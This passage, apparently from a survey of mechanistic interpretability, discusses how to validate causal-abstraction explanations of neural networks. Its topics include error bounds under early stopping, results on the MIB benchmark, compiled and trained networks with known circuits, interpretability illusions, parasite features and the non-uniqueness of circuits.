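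A score from a finite number of tests needs a margin of error. The textbook margins assume that researchers fix the number of tests in advance. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes a chance run of successes look like a finding.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes two ways to compute bounds that remain valid under this practice. Both apply to any score between 0 and 1, such as IIA. The simpler one starts from a standard formula, Hoeffding's bound. After n tests, the true average lies within

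√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one, except with probability δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.043. To allow a check after every test, the method divides the 5% among all possible stopping points and gives the nth check a share proportional to 1/n². The shares add up to 5%, so the chance that any of the bounds is ever wrong is at most 5%. The margin after 1,000 tests rises to 0.095.

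The other method can be pictured as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one euro and bets against the claim that an explanation's fidelity is 0.90. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − 0.90), where Y is the test result and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If the fidelity were 0.90, the bets would be fair, and the money would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. Reaching 20 euros therefore rules out 0.90 with 95% confidence. If every test succeeds and the stake is 0.5, the money grows by 5% each time and passes 20 euros after 62 tests.

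In an experiment with a network that recognises handwritten digits, the simplified model kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units' activations for those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated fidelity was 0.99. The betting method took 64 tests to confirm a fidelity of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding method took 1,141. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same simplified model's estimated fidelity was 0.69. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how they chose the interventions.

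A second experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on indirect object identification (IOI). The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuits consisted of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Patching in a circuit of 3 heads restored 96.4% of the correct behaviour, and patching in 13 heads restored 97.2%. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was about half a percentage point either way, so the two intervals overlapped.

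The method also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the more they oversample a kind of intervention, the less weight they give its results. But sampling based on past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to confirm a high fidelity, compared with 1,217 for plain random sampling. Random sampling needed fewer tests even to show that a fidelity was low, with a median of 88 compared with 118.

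Valid bounds do not correct a poor measure. For example, the IIA of the explanation with the wrong intermediate value would have a tight interval close to 100%, because the two outputs always agree.

### Comparing methods on trained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, tests methods that produce explanations on four trained language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The main tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating high-level variables. Part of the test data is private, and the private IOI data contains names and objects absent from the public data.

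In the circuit track, a method ranks the network's components or connections by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from this ranking, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. Everything outside the circuit takes its activation from a matched input with a different answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the whole network. Values above 1 are possible, because a circuit may omit components that normally hold the preference back.

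*MIB* summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes in two ways. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the network does. CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so any difference from the network makes it worse. If f is 1.5 at some size, the extra 0.5 improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD suits someone who wants to explain what the network does, including its mistakes.

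The most successful methods in the original comparison belong to the edge attribution patching (EAP) family. Patching each connection separately would take one run per connection, so EAP uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging several gradients, as Integrated Gradients does. It has two versions, one that varies the input and one that varies the activations. The input version did best on average on both CPR and CMD.

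In the variable track, a method must find the directions that carry a given high-level variable, and the score for most tasks is IIA. The benchmark tests only examples that the model answers correctly. DAS had the highest average score across layers for every variable except the carried digit in addition on Gemma-2. This is partly because DAS learns its directions from the high-level model, while the other methods learn only which ready-made directions to select. Among those other methods, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's ordinary units.

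DAS's lead often disappears if we compare only each method's best layer. For the answer to an easy science question on Gemma-2, DAS reached 94% and copying the entire activation vector reached 100%. If a layer already holds the finished answer, copying the entire vector transfers that answer, so a perfect score there is weak evidence that a method can isolate a variable.

### Whether the rankings hold

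Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ran a public competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and achieved especially strong CPR scores. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, then chose the circuit by mathematical optimisation. The table gives CMD scores for this entry, for random circuits and for some of the original methods (lower is better, and a dash means no score).

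| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
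| Stable connections, optimised choice | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

All of these methods beat random circuits, but their ranking depends on the task and the model. Varying the activations is among the best methods for IOI on Qwen-2.5 but the worst of the three EAP methods on hard science questions. For IOI, exact patching ties for first place on GPT-2 but beats only random circuits on Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests that it used too few examples for this slow method.

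Small gaps in score may also be due to chance, because the multiple-choice task has only 50 private test questions. For a percentage based on 50 independent tests, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about 19 points, even without early stopping.

The ranking of methods can also depend on whether they are scored by CPR or CMD. For multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1, a method that ranks whole components instead of connections had the best CPR in the competition's results, 1.87, but its CMD was 0.33, far worse than EAP's 0.09. Entrants can also tune a method to one measure. The entry that discarded unstable connections used one selection rule for CMD and another for CPR, according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025).

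Later work has improved the scores further. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on Llama-3.1 and reported the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with a recent rival, MAttr, on the benchmark's public test data. JuntaLearner had the better CMD, while MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full network did.

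Vaidyanathan and colleagues also explain why scoring one component at a time can mislead. In GPT-2's circuit for IOI, the main heads supply the right name, and backup heads take over if the main ones are disabled. Patching the main heads therefore has an effect of only 0.14, while patching the backups has an effect of 0.74. If the experimenter also holds later components at their normal values so that they can't compensate, the main heads have the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. JuntaLearner tests whole sets of heads, with or without holding later components fixed in this way.

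Backups also mean that the network may not need a circuit, even if that circuit can reproduce the behaviour. The researchers therefore also measure how much performance falls when only the circuit is patched. From this they subtract the average damage to other tasks, because patching a circuit made of general-purpose parts would harm every task. JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on both measures.

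### Networks built around a known mechanism

These faithfulness scores don't show whether a method has found the true circuit, because nobody independently knows what the true circuits in trained models are. Two projects address this by choosing a mechanism first and then building a network that implements it.

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a program written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer that carries it out exactly, without training. The compiler assigns each variable a location in the network, so the correct alignment map is known. The compiled network in the benchmark of Méloux and colleagues ranks each number by counting how many of the others are smaller.

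InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), also starts with a chosen mechanism but obtains the weights by training. It uses a stricter form of the interchange training described earlier, one that also penalizes the network when components outside the intended circuit affect the output.

*MIB* trained a network of this kind to perform IOI with a known circuit, then checked each method's ranking of connections against that circuit. The score is the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. EAP-IG with varied activations did best, at 0.81. The variant that did best overall on the trained models scored 0.71, tying for sixth place with information flow routes, which had done worse than random circuits for IOI on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings, although it had the best CMD for the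 same task on GPT-2.

Good faithfulness scores on trained models did not predict which methods would find the known circuit in the artificial network. One artificial network is not enough to conclude that the rankings on trained models are mistaken.

It is still unclear how closely such networks resemble ordinary trained ones. A compiled network keeps its variables in separate, known places, so a method that works on it may fail on a network like C, whose units carry mixtures of variables. InterpBench's networks are closer to ordinary ones in that gradient descent sets their weights. But their training suppresses influences from outside the circuit, whereas GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail. The *MIB* paper also notes that InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple, because people must design the circuits by hand.

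An explanation method that fails on networks whose mechanism is known has a clear problem, since its explanation can be checked against the correct one and the setting is unusually simple. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, which have complications that these networks lack.

### Benchmarks that score a proxy

Other benchmarks measure a property that a good explanation should have and don't require the correct explanation to be known. SAEBench tests how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations and how cleanly they separate features. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, if an intervention transfers the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language.

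Méloux and colleagues object that a method can do well on such properties and still recover the wrong causal structure. The objection applies more strongly to reconstruction, which does not test whether the model uses the directions.

RAVEL's test is closer to causal abstraction because each intervention has a predicted result. *MIB* includes part of it, with three attributes of cities: country, continent and language. The answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half. Copying the whole activation vector, which changes every attribute at once, scored between 45% and 53% on average. DAS scored between 57% and 75%. These results show that DAS can partly separate the attributes, but RAVEL does not test how the model computes that Paris is in Europe.

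## How flexible the map from network to explanation may be

The alignment map is known in advance for a simulated gas or a compiled transformer, but researchers have to learn it for a trained network. The score then depends on which maps the search may consider. In network C, the S-first explanation failed when the map was limited to single units or rotations, but fitted perfectly with an invertible linear map. The explanation was true of C, so the first two kinds of map were too restrictive. But a map can also be flexible enough to make a false explanation fit, so a high score alone does not show that an explanation is true.

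According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in some other way. But allowing every map makes it possible to find almost any algorithm in almost any network, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses it.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Their theorem concerns the form of causal abstraction that researchers test in practice, with interchange interventions. The map may rewrite a layer's activations in any way that loses no information. Every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

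1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
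5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, in two steps. The first step gives every naturally occurring state new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the state. This is always possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. In the three-digit task, the input (1, 2, 3) might get the code 0.123 in every coordinate, and (5, 4, 6) the code 0.546. A lookup table can then translate any coordinate into S, or into any other variable.

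The second step handles patches, such as copying the S coordinate from (5, 4, 6) into the state for (1, 2, 3). This gives the pair (0.546, 0.123), which no input produces, so we can choose which activations the pair stands for. By the third condition, some activations make the network output 12, and we choose one such setting. The explanation also predicts 12, so the test succeeds. But the sum 5 + 4 + 3 is built into the map, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer.

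This construction does not apply to Network B because the network violates the second condition. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets that condition with probability 1, if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third condition can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but in practice such models still seem able to produce every word.

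### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The same researchers therefore repeated the DAS experiments with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network.

On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps reproduced a pattern from the original DAS study. For the two algorithms that compare pairs, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were harder to reach there. With the flexible map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80%. For one algorithm, which stores the whole first object, every map gave an IIA of about 50%, roughly what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. The layer seems to contain that object, so the researchers attribute the failure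 to the limited capacity of their map.

The experiments also covered Pythia, a family of language models, on the name-completion task IOI. The algorithm's one variable records which of the two names the sentence repeats. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the flexible map also aligned the algorithm with the smaller ones. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size, and better than for the fully trained small models. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

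The largest of these models began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

### What linear maps miss

That last result is a good argument for the usual remedy of allowing only rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find the argument intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. IIA with their linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may add some ability of its own.

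The remedy assumes that networks encode information linearly, in directions or flat subspaces, but there is evidence that they don't always. Other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, that non-linear probes recover sentence structure better than linear ones, and that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly.

Some of this evidence is compatible with linear maps. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map that assigns two dimensions to the day of the week can transfer the day from one input to another. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the linear hypothesis is about whether features add and scale, and allows a feature to occupy several dimensions. But no linear map can separate the variables in some other encodings. For example, if a network stored S and z in a single unit as 10S + z, the last digit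 would be z and the rest would be S. No change of axes could separate them, because a single unit has only one direction.

### Interpretability illusions

Linear maps can also find features that the network does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input to its output. The first unit holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but connects to the output with a weight of 2. The third holds the input and connects to the output with a weight of 1, so it alone determines the output.

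Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the diagonal direction between the first two units does the same. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs, and projecting this difference onto the diagonal adds 2 to both units. The second unit is now 2, which adds 4 to the output. An experimenter could conclude that the diagonal carries the input to the output, although neither of its units contributes to the output when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but doesn't vary.

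They suggest two checks. One removes the disconnected part of the direction and patches only the rest. In the toy network this leaves the second unit, which is 0 on both inputs, so the patch has no effect. The other compares how much the activations vary along the two parts on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a disconnected direction does not by itself make an intervention unfaithful. (Atticus Geiger, a leading developer of causal abstraction, is an author of both the original paper and the reply.) A genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. In network C, for example, raising S by 1 adds 1 to both units, and part of that change lies along (1, −2), a direction that has no effect on the output (2a + b)/3, yet S is still a real variable in C. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular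 ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader class of false features. In a parasite feature, the alignment map links two directions that are not linked in the network. One is a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups. The other is a steering direction, along which a change in activation reliably changes the output. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

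Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. Because this neuron has no outgoing connections, the model's behavior doesn't change. But a map can now use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If the experimenter patches this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb becomes plural. The test therefore supports the false hypothesis that the model uses plural verbs for women.

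The same thing can happen in the three-digit task. Network D is network B with a third unit that holds y and has no connection to the output:

| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | x | 1 |
| Second | y + z | 1 |
| Third | y | 0 |

D never computes x + y on the way to its output. But a linear map can define S as the sum of the first and third units, and make every change to S by changing only the first unit. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (5, 4, 6), S has to rise from 3 to 9, so the first unit rises from 1 to 7 and the output from 6 to 12, as the S-first explanation predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so the false explanation has an IIA of 100%. Deleting the inert unit turns D back into B, where the same explanation can't be made to fit.

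Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a link under three conditions. A steering direction must exist, a discriminative direction must exist, and the two groups of inputs must be far enough apart. The last condition is

g / s > (M + t) / 2δ.

Here δ is the minimum distance of each group from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and s is the largest spread within a group. Along the steering direction, the output changes at the thresholds t and −t, M is the largest natural activation, and g is the smallest distance between a natural activation and a threshold.

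The formula follows from two requirements on the map. Let k be the distance a patch moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. If the base and source are in different groups, they are more than 2δ apart, and the patch must be large enough to change the output from any starting point, so 2δk must be at least M + t. If they are in the same group, the patch must not change the output, so sk must be less than g. With δ = 1, s = 0.2, M = 2, t = 1 and g = 0.5, any k between 1.5 and 2.5 meets both requirements. The conditions don't require the two directions to be related, and they may even be perpendicular.

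k isn't a free parameter in a rotation, because a rotation reads and writes along the same direction. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, including δ > M + t. In network D, a rotated direction through the first and third units produces only half of the required change. If the inert unit held 10y instead of y, a rotated direction would produce 99% of it. The output in the example would then be 11.94 instead of 12, and rounding to whole numbers would again give an IIA of 100%.

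### Parasites in trained language models

The experiments used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotate the whole activation vector, apply an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and exchange one of those two.

The first task tested the hypothesis from the thought experiment on Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. All the subjects were singular, and the map had to make the model prefer a plural verb when the source sentence had a feminine subject. The slightly more flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, while rotations had weaker ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible maps raised the odds of the intended verb by a factor of about 17 on average at the best layer, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, possibly because rotations find parasites there too. Limiting the search to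 rotations may therefore not rule parasites out.

Researchers actually hold the hypothesis in the second task. *MIB*, the benchmark for explanations of trained models, includes a variable that records whether the units digits in an addition produce a carry. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but no rotation had aligned the carry with its activations, whereas the more flexible map did.

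The flexible map's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this feature to add 10. Taken alone, that success would seem to favor flexible maps, since a rotation may have been too rigid to find the carry. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to make the carry add or subtract other numbers, and for every number from 1 to 9, the patched model gave the intended wrong answer at least 96.6% of the time. These maps worked even though no one would propose that the model adds 7 when it carries.

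### Activations outside their normal range

A patch can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. The first unit of network D normally holds a digit, but after the patch it holds the source's S minus the base's y, which can be anything from −9 to 18. This value falls outside the range from 0 to 9 for 33% of all pairs of inputs. If the next layer limited the unit to that range, D would still answer every ordinary input correctly, but the IIA of the false explanation would drop from 100% to 67%.

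*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to intervene on a network without pushing it outside its natural states. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching coordinates is guaranteed to stay within the natural states only if they fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The paper also reports measured shifts away from the natural states in trained models for sparse autoencoders, Boundless DAS and patches that add the average difference between two groups.

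Whether the shift matters depends on the claim. If the unusual part of the state has no effect on later layers, a claim about the network's output is unaffected. The shift is dangerous when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one worked example, a network chooses between classes A and B by adding up three units, and a positive total means A. The third unit is 0 on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states changes the decision to A, but the whole total of 0.5 comes from the third unit. The test therefore appears to confirm that the network uses this difference, when the change in decision depends on a hidden pathway. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a test in a single context could miss the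 problem.

Grant and colleagues reduce the shift by training the map with a penalty that grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended values. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The researchers warn that a smaller shift makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Parasite features are one example, because the steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs. The patched state may then be one that the network often reaches, but never for this base input. In network D, this is true of the other 67% of pairs.

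### Checking a learned map

Testing a map on new inputs shows whether it has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Several researchers have stressed that interpretability results should be robust and generalise, including defenders of causal abstraction such as Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard in a 2025 paper. Maps may generalise better if they keep activations close to their natural states. In synthetic tests by Grant and colleagues, maps that shifted activations less also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

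But parasite features can pass this check. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama-3.1-8B read short reviews, and a map linked the topic of a review (entertainment or food) to its verdict. Patching the topic raised the odds of the intended verdict by a factor of 37, even when the test used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. The topic and verdict directions are both real properties of the model, so they also apply to new words.

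A baseline with random weights is a good check on flexible maps, because a method that finds the IOI algorithm in an untrained model would find it in any model. The baseline is probably less useful against parasites, which rely on steering directions that a model may acquire only in training. A better control for parasites is to train the same kind of map on a hypothesis known to be false, such as a carry that adds 7. If the false hypothesis scores as well as the one being tested, the score is not evidence for either.

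*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with another baseline, which needs no training and copies the entire state from the source. The learned direction often has the larger effect, even though it transfers only part of what the whole copy does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as the whole copy.

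Patching part of a network's state can change the output more than copying the whole state. Suppose that two inputs differ by 1 in the first of two units and not at all in the second, and that the output is the sum of both units. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes it by 1.21, because this also changes the second unit. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21, and the two effects add up to 1. In general, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effects exceed that of the whole. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, making the effect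 of copying the whole state the target, most of the excess disappeared.

This comparison should expose the false link between gender and verbs. Both subjects are singular, so copying the whole state should leave the verb singular, and any large effect of the learned direction is an excess. The comparison is less informative if copying the whole state changes several variables at once. In network D, the false patch raises the output by 6 and copying the whole state raises it by 9, so the comparison shows no excess. Scoring by IIA can also hide an excess, because it records only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

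Ablation tests whether the network needs the feature. Removing the third unit of network D leaves every output unchanged, although the map depends on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the two dimensions that the carry map found reduced addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions gave 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the map's dimensions may matter slightly more than random ones. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost the carry completely should do much worse. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed components, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. The small drop is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions for addition. Ablation can't be used for the gender task, because there is no correct behaviour to damage.

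The geometry of the learned plane is further evidence. The researchers moved the model's state to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For genuine agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the gender and carry maps, all the original sentences lay in a region where the output didn't change. The two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, and the output changed along the other. This pattern is expected of two unrelated directions, but it doesn't prove that they are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues say that independence between directions is hard to define in a deep network, and they offer only conditions that should usually be sufficient for it. In the gender task, the rules of grammar are enough to reject the map. A carry does add 10 to an answer, so the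 case against the carry map depends on the geometry, the ablation and the success of the absurd alternatives.

Even if this carry map is a parasite, the model may still compute the carry elsewhere, possibly in a non-linear form. Finding it there would require a more flexible map, which would need even stricter checks.

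## Choosing among several valid explanations of one network

Even if researchers agree on how flexible the alignment map may be, several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass all their tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) describes this as a failure of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, a network's explanation is identifiable if only one explanation meets the criteria for validity.

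Two explanations are incompatible in this sense if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A list of word scores and a circuit are therefore not incompatible.

### Counting every valid explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues worked with networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways:

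- Circuit first: they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR. They then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched each unit's activations.
- Algorithm first: they wrote down formulas for XOR, tried assigning the intermediate steps to different groups of units, and kept the alignments with an IIA of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search on this network tested only two formulas. Both fitted, with a combined total of 159 perfect alignments.

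Many of the interpretations come from the choice of which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "at least one input is true" if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and "both inputs are true" if we count only 2. Both interpretations match every activation. In one circuit from another XOR network, the researchers found 24 interpretations. In half of them, one unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in the other half the roles are swapped.

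Some of the variety is superficial. For that second network, four of 56 possible formulas had perfect alignments. Two of the four differ only in whether a unit's high activation counts as true or false, and the other two contain a redundant step.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

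These counts depend on lenient criteria. A circuit only had to give the right answers, and IIA does not test the unmapped components. An intervention could distinguish the two readings of the adding unit. If the unit computes "both inputs are true", replacing an activation of 0 with 1 should change nothing, but if it computes "at least one", the replacement may have an effect. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. The Causal Abstraction Error, which Méloux proposed with other colleagues in 2026, includes such a check.

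Larger models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the first step, such as who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar").

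Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. The neurons may not specifically represent Simba, because activations from unrelated questions also weakened the original answer.

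### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits that share few connections may still be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A language model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four.

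They used ACDC, a standard circuit-finding method that removes a connection if replacing its activation with one from an altered input barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared an average of only 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

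To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five sets of words and added those found for only one band. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on that band, which suggests that the added connections were not very specialised. The connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

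A method that never finds specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small networks on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Disabling different groups of components confirmed that six of the networks used separate routes. In these networks, circuits for different routes shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same route shared 79%. Connections specific to one route did not help on the other.

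The researchers also swapped activations between bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source input at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two inputs came from the same band. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because the swaps copied the complete state at the last word and worked best in late layers, where the model has probably already found the answer. Such a swap could succeed even if the model found the answer differently for rare and common words.

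Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, matching verbs to subjects, circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands, but without this asymmetry. The study covers one family of models, and its circuits do not record the word at which a connection is active, so it could miss specialisation at that level.

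The results also leave open why so many circuits work. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may capture the same computation, or the model may contain several independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence for the first two explanations. To test the third, they would have to disable several circuits in the same model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement. It searched for circuits for the name-completion task IOI in GPT-2 Small, using thousands of combinations of settings from published implementations, and 7,561 of these combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

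The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search settings the same for all bands and checked that the circuits performed well. Mahale varied the settings, and a third of the resulting circuits had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections. Circuits that small may leave out different parts of a mechanism, so they could behave differently even if the model has only one mechanism.

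### When two methods disagree and both pass

If two methods return incompatible explanations that both score 100%, the score gives no reason to prefer either. Failing a test refutes an explanation, but passing it doesn't show that the rival explanation is wrong. Researchers need a test on which the two explanations make different predictions. For circuits, they can also check whether each circuit works on the inputs used to find the other.

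One reply is that a network doesn't need a single explanation, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which explanations only have to help people predict or control what the network does. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues similarly defended DAS against the charge that it produces illusions by pointing out that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

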